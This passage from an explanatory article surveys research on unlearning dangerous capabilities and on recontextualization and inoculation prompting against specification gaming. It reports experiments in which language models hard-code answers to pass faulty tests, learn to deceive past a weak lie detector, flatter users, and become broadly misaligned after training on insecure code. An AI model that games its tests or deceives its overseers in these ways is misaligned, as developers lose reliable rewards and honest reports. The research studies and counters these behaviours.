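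Lee also speculated that distilling a deceptive model into a fresh network might produce a student that actually has the traits the teacher only pretends to have. Lee based this on other researchers' finding that hidden traits pass from teacher to student through unrelated data only when the two start from the same weights. The team had not tested the idea on a deceptive model. If the finding applies, it is also a reason for caution about UNDO at low α, because the student starts out mostly as a shrunken copy of the teacher.

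Later research on methods that use less compute gives some reason to doubt Lee's strongest claim. *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* (2025) reports 50 unlearning runs, each followed by the same fine-tuning attack. Once general performance had fallen by even a tenth of a percent, the attack could usually reverse any further unlearning. The paper concludes that unlearning should not harm general performance at all.

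This finding is compatible with UNDO's, though it sounds like the opposite. An attacker can repair damage left in a released model, and doing so may also restore the capability. UNDO repairs the damage before release, using a teacher that does not display the capability. The remaining disagreement is over whether a method that barely disturbs the model can ever be robust. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) offers some evidence that such a method can get closer to robustness. When the researchers added a further technique to CIR on an 8-billion-parameter model, substantially less of the knowledge came back after relearning, and MMLU scores were about the same or better.

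*Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) reports a similar result for a 7-billion-parameter model. After standard unlearning, the model answered 26% of WMDP's biology questions correctly, close to chance, but a relearning test raised that to 63%. With the researchers' addition, it reached only 36% after relearning. The test was much lighter than the ones Lee and colleagues used on their small models. Both papers measure improvement over other methods that need little compute, an easier standard to meet than the robustness of a filtered model.

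*Distance Is Not Enough* (2026) compared two predictors of resistance to relearning across several methods and families of models. A measure of how the forget and retain data align was more reliable than the distance the weights had moved from their original values. Some researchers had proposed that unlearning is more robust when this distance is greater. UNDO damages every weight by the same rule. If alignment matters more than distance, a more selective version might be as robust with less repair, and both Fabien and the team thought targeted noise was worth trying.

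None of this work settles how well UNDO itself performs on large models. No published independent test appears to have used enough distillation data to check the team's explanation for the Gemma result.

### Planning for removal before training

Several of Woodworth's co-authors have also worked on training models so that a capability is easy to remove later. In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) reserved a small part of a network for an unwanted subject. Text labeled as being about that subject updates only the reserved part, which the developer deletes after training. They used this method to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Relearning biology then took seven times as much fine-tuning as it did for a model that had unlearned it through RMU, and the same amount as for a model trained with strict data filtering. The method slowed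 the learning of general knowledge by about 6%.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, including Cloud and Foote, added a small removable module for each sensitive subject. A company could leave a module in place for a trusted laboratory and switch it off for everyone else. One training run produced five versions of a model that would otherwise have needed five runs on filtered data. The versions behaved much like models trained on filtered data at sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters. In an 800-million-parameter comparison, which did not include UNDO, fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt unlearning but had much less effect on the modular model.

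The modules also worked better when labels were missing. With half the training data unlabeled, the filtered models did as well on the unwanted subjects as a normal model 85% of the way through its training, while the modular model did only as well as a normal model 60% of the way through.

Both approaches require the developer to decide before pretraining what might need to be removed. Developers can apply UNDO to an existing model, including when they discover a dangerous capability only after training. Researchers judge all three methods largely by how close they come to data filtering. However, Rosati, Carbo and colleagues (2026) showed in *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* that the absence of information from a model does not by itself guarantee slow relearning, even when developers filtered that information out before training.

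## Training models not to exploit flawed rewards

Besides unlearning, Woodworth's other main project with Team Shard is about what a model learns to do when its reward is slightly wrong. In *Specification gaming*, Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020) use the title phrase for behavior that meets an objective as written without achieving what its designers intended, such as a student copying a classmate's homework to get a good mark. The boat-racing program in Woodworth's thesis is another example. Language models do the same when they write code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or win approval by agreeing with everything a user believes.

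In the October 2025 forum post *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues argued that fixing a flawed reward is often impractical. For instance, people tend to rate flattering answers highly, and there is no obvious way to collect ratings without that bias. Relabeling data is also expensive. Their method, recontextualization, changes the prompts and keeps the reward as it is. The team thanked Woodworth in the post for "invaluable support", and he is a co-author of the project's paper. The recontextualization figures below come from the post, and the paper has updated experiments.

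### Swapping the prompt

Suppose developers suspect that their reward function misses some lies. Recontextualization then works as follows:

1. A user asks whether a project is on schedule. The developers add "be honest to the user" to the prompt, and the model answers that the project is a week late.
2. The usual reward function scores the answer, flaws included.
3. The developers replace the added instruction with "lie to the user" and leave the answer as it is.
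4. Training adjusts the model according to the score, as if it had given that answer to the new prompt.

The cycle repeats throughout training. The instructions can be milder than these, as long as the training prompt is more permissive of misbehavior than the prompt that produced the answer.

The team reasons that this never rewards a model for misbehaving after a request to behave well. An honest answer teaches the model to be honest even if the prompt invites a lie. If the reward function misses a lie, the model learns to lie when asked to, which is less harmful than learning to lie in general.

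Suppose, using invented rates, that a model lies in 5% of answers when told to be honest, 20% with no instruction and 80% when told to lie, and that the flawed reward doubles the share of lies among the answers that training reinforces. With no instruction, training pushes the model's rate of lying from 20% toward 40%. With recontextualization, the answers are generated under the honesty instruction, so only 10% of the reinforced ones are lies, and training pushes the rate under "lie to the user" from 80% down toward 10%. The method works if that push toward honesty carries over to ordinary prompts, which only experiments can establish.

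### The opposite swap

If a model writes answers under a prompt that encourages misbehavior and is then trained on them under a neutral prompt, it learns to misbehave without encouragement. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner (2025) found in *Training a reward hacker despite perfect labels* that this can happen even when every answer in the training data is good.

The researchers gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one test case was wrong, and told it to pass the tests even if it had to write a special case for the wrong one. The model wrote such a special case, or "hacked", 28% of the time. The researchers discarded the hacks, checked the remaining 146 solutions partly by hand, and trained the model on them with the instruction removed from the prompts. The model then hacked more often than before on new problems of the same kind. When the researchers kept the instruction in the training prompts,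 it hacked less.

The invented rates above would not predict this, because the training answers contained no hacks. However, they did contain the model's reasoning. Half of the reasoning passages mentioned the test cases, 32% included a stated intention to pass them, and 20% noted that one was wrong. The researchers concluded that they had reinforced thinking about hacking, and that this outweighed the effect of the honest solutions. Commenters suggested training on the code alone, which would test this directly, and the researchers agreed that it would be valuable.

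The result also depends on the model. After training on the same solutions, GPT-4o hacked more than before, while GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini, which already hacked often, hacked less. All three hacked more than they did when trained with the instruction left in.

### Context distillation and inoculation prompting

Recontextualization is a broader form of context distillation. In context distillation, developers generate answers with a helpful instruction in the prompt, such as "be honest", and then train the model on those answers with the instruction removed, so that it follows the instruction without being told. Recontextualization also allows a training prompt that asks for the opposite of what the developers want.

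It shares that feature with inoculation prompting, which two other groups developed at about the same time. Inoculation prompting usually uses a fixed set of training answers that show an unwanted behavior, and adds a request for that behavior to the prompts. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained Qwen-2-7B on code that always cheated by hard-coding the expected result. With two of the four inoculation prompts they tried, the model wrote more correct solutions than it had before training, apparently because it still learned Python syntax and how to follow the format. Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, trained GPT-4.1 on answers in capitalized Spanish, with "You always speak in Spanish" in the prompt. When later prompted without that sentence, the model answered in English but often still used capitals.

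Tan and colleagues suggest that the prompt makes the unwanted trait less surprising, so training changes the model's general behavior less. In the invented example, training on a dataset containing only lies would raise the rate of lying from 20% to 100% with no instruction, but only from 80% to 100% with the instruction "lie to the user". This fits Wichers and colleagues' finding that prompts which bring out more of the bad behavior before training tend to prevent it better, with correlations between 0.57 and 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, the untrained model ignored the prompts, so they could not be ranked this way.

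In reinforcement learning, unlike in training on a fixed dataset, the model generates its own training data, so prompting it to misbehave during generation produces more misbehavior to reinforce. The recontextualization team gave this reason when a commenter asked why using "lie to the user" during both generation and training had done poorly in their deception experiment. Recontextualization avoids the problem by adding the request only after the model has answered.

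### Gameable criteria, faulty tests and flattery

The team first used a dataset in which users request a task and mention a crude measure of success, such as the presence of certain keywords. GPT-4.1-mini wrote 50 answers to each request, and the team trained it on the one that scored best by the crude measure. Another model then rated how much the trained model exploited such measures, on a scale of 0 to 10. This score rose whenever the team used the same prompt for writing and training, even if that prompt discouraged exploits. It fell by 0.34 points when the writing prompt discouraged exploits and the training prompt encouraged them, while answer quality stayed around 9.2 out of 10. Reversing these two prompts raised the score by 1.3 to 1.85 points.

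A general request to overfit to the evaluation criteria worked better than one that named the particular cheat. The team concluded that developers may not need to foresee exactly how a model will exploit a reward. That would help in practice, since Wichers and colleagues list having to know the bad behavior in advance as a limitation of their method.

In the second experiment, GPT-4.1-mini solved short Python problems with three visible tests, the first of which was wrong. The team then trained it on the solutions that passed the most tests. Ordinary training raised the share of hacks to as much as 33%. When the team had the model write solutions under the prompt "never hard code test cases" and trained it on them under "do anything to pass the test cases", the trained model produced about 11% hacks and over 53% correct solutions. Swapping the prompts also improved behavior when the team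 did not select solutions by score, so some of the benefit comes from the contrast between the prompts, regardless of the reward.

For sycophancy, the team trained Qwen3-8B-Base for three rounds with a reward for both answer quality and flattery of the user. Recontextualization matched ordinary training on quality and produced less flattery. On a measure of what the team wanted, it scored about 16.5, against 15.5 for ordinary training. The version with the best balance of quality and sycophancy used a prompt that discouraged flattery when generating answers and a neutral prompt for training, which is ordinary context distillation combined with a reward. Asking for misbehavior in the training prompt seems to have mattered in the coding task, but it isn't always what helps.

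### The deception experiment

The team trained Llama-3.1-8B with a reward that relied on a lie detector that caught 70% of lies. Ordinary training raised the rate of deception by up to 48.6 percentage points. Changing the prompt from "be honest" to a neutral one lowered it by 1.7 points. A heavier penalty for drifting from its original behavior could also prevent deception, but the model then improved less on the reward.

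The team later found that their training algorithm, GRPO, explained part of this. GRPO compares an answer's probability under the model being trained with its probability when the model wrote it, and limits the influence of answers for which the two differ too much. Swapping the prompt made them differ greatly, so many answers had no effect on training and the model changed less. The team got comparable results when they created the same mismatch artificially in ordinary training, or swapped in random instructions. They now recommend a different calculation that avoids the mismatch. They maintain that the meaning of the prompts still matters, but the original deception figures are weak evidence for this. The coding and gameable-criteria experiments are better evidence because they did not use GRPO, and in the latter, irrelevant instructions did not help.

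### When the reward is already good

Developers often don't know how flawed their reward is, so the team repeated the deception experiment with a detector that caught 95% of lies. They compared ordinary training with a version of recontextualization in which the model wrote answers with no instruction, then was trained on them with the instruction "lie to the user". The true reward in the table gives no credit for deceptive answers.

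| Model | Deception rate | Training reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.2% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Ordinary training | 4.4% | 1.97 | 1.90 |
| Recontextualization | 6.0% | 1.81 | 1.71 |

A commenter thought this important because it implies that developers should not use the method when they are unsure whether training would otherwise cause the misbehavior. The 1.6-point gap in deception could be due to chance, since the two rates have standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8 points. The 10% loss of true reward is somewhat harder to dismiss. The team replied that recontextualization allows more improvement than penalties strong enough to prevent specification gaming, and that they had never claimed it would always be without drawbacks.

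The commenter also proposed recontextualizing only the prompts that a low-compute classifier flagged as risky. The team liked the idea but noted that if a reward function can't detect a behavior reliably, a classifier may not either. They suggested setting the classifier's threshold low enough to flag most of the risky prompts. The commenter thought that even this might halve the number of prompts recontextualized unnecessarily.

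### Following instructions

Recontextualization trains a model on answers that don't follow the prompt, so it might teach the model to ignore instructions. In the deception experiment with the weaker detector, about 25% of the model's answers were deceptive at the start, but the training prompt could instruct it to lie every time. Accuracy on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, began at 68%. It stayed near 65% under ordinary training and fell to about 51% under the worst version of recontextualization. The loss did not appear with the stronger detector. In the other experiments, the loss was about 3 points for sycophancy and small for gameable criteria.

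A fall from 68% to 51% would be a serious defect in a commercial assistant. The team acknowledged the problem but had not solved it. They were also unsure whether the method would still work in much longer training runs.

The same stubbornness also makes the trained models harder to talk into misbehaving. One commenter suspected that recontextualization merely teaches a model that it can get away with misbehavior when the prompt encourages it. The team responded by testing models with prompts that did encourage it. In the coding task, models hacked over 60% of the time after ordinary training and less than 35% after recontextualization. When told to lie, the Llama model lied about 97% of the time after ordinary training, 88% before any training and 80% after recontextualization. The rates after recontextualization are still high, but they are lower than the others, and the commenter's theory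 predicts they would be higher.

A co-author of the paper by Wichers and colleagues later raised a more basic objection. When a model hacks because the prompt told it to, training can strengthen the link between that prompt and the hack, so the hack disappears when the prompt is removed. Under recontextualization, the model produces any hacks without being told to, perhaps even against an instruction. The training prompt may not explain such a hack, so the model could learn it as a general habit. In the invented example, these hacks are the 10% of reinforced answers that are still lies. Nobody in the discussion had tested this argument about how training assigns credit. The co-author suggested discarding answers that would be very unlikely under the training prompt.

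### Later tests of inoculation prompting

Other researchers have since tested inoculation prompting more widely. Their results are only indirectly relevant to recontextualization, but both methods depend on a training prompt that the developers later remove.

Results from reinforcement learning conflict. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports that two Qwen models exploited a loophole nearly 100% of the time during training with an inoculation prompt, and almost never once it was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, a project advised by Neel Nanda and Josh Engels, a smaller Qwen model hacked about 79% of the time after training with no safeguard. Inoculation prompts gave partial protection that varied greatly from run to run, and some models still learned the hack almost completely. The most protective prompt also reduced coding performance the most. Each setup was run only three times, so the average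 is a poor guide to what a developer should expect from a single expensive run.

Several papers examine whether the bad behavior is really gone. Tan and colleagues had already found that other prompts could bring it back, including "You write secure code" for a model trained on insecure code. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested eight copies of GPT-4.1 trained on insecure code under the prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant". Training on such code normally causes emergent misalignment, in which a model starts to behave badly on unrelated subjects. The inoculated models still did so under some harmless system prompts. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) offers a partial explanation from experiments on Qwen2.5 models. The behavior returned most strongly under prompts that put the model in an internal state similar to the one it had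 been in during inoculated training. Similar wording was a poorer predictor. This resembles the suppressed capabilities in the unlearning research, which were absent from ordinary answers but recoverable.

Riché and Warncke (2026), who had both worked on the paper by Tan and colleagues, question the explanation itself in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*. They found that a fixed but arbitrary training prompt can also keep a trait from appearing elsewhere, because the model learns to show the trait only when it sees that prompt. Cloud had similarly found in one experiment that a random string worked about as well as a meaningful prompt. If this learned dependence on the prompt were the full explanation, it would affect useful skills too, and Riché and Warncke did find that wanted traits could become weaker without the training prompt.

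However, *Inoculation Prompting Composes With Alignment Pretraining* gives evidence that the prompt's meaning matters. Across three models with 6.9 billion parameters each, a strong inoculation prompt cut emergent misalignment from about 7% to 0.2–0.3%. Prompts that asked for the bad trait worked better than placebo prompts. Some of the protection remained even when the inoculation prompt was present during testing, which is when a model that had only learned to misbehave on cue should have misbehaved most.

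Sycophancy may be a harder case, because a model that stops agreeing with a false claim still has to give the right answer. *Why Inoculation Prompting Fails on Sycophancy* reports that inoculated models rarely answered correctly on arithmetic problems designed to rule out shortcuts. Recontextualization might do better, since the model can write its training answers under an instruction to correct the user. The team's sycophancy experiment rated general answer quality, so testing both methods on those arithmetic problems would compare them more directly.
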